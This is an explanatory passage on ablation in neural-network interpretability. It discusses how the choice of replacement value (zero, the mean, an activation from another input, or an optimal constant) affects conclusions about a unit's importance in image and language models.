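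Removing a unit means replacing its activation with a constant, and the choice of constant affects the result. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer has learned to subtract 10 from it. Setting the unit to zero makes the result of that subtraction −10 instead of a value between −1 and 1. The network might then fail because it has never processed such a value, even if the unit carried almost no useful information. Setting such a unit to 10 would do little harm.

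After a ReLU, zero is often a reasonable replacement value because many units are already at zero for most images. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their averages damaged their CIFAR-10 networks more than replacing them with zeros. This is likely because an average can also be an unusual value for a unit. If a lamp unit is at 0 for most images and at 20 for a few, setting it to an average of 1 corresponds to a faint lamp in every image.

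Researchers who study language models are more wary of setting activations to zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers to replace an activation with its average or with one from a different input, because both keep the model closer to its usual range. These replacements remove only what varies between the chosen inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages to check that the findings don't depend on that choice.

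*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a unit's output with the constant that harms the model least. Any remaining damage must then come from losing the information in the unit's variation, not from a badly chosen constant. This doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, since a unit with an exact duplicate may still appear useless.
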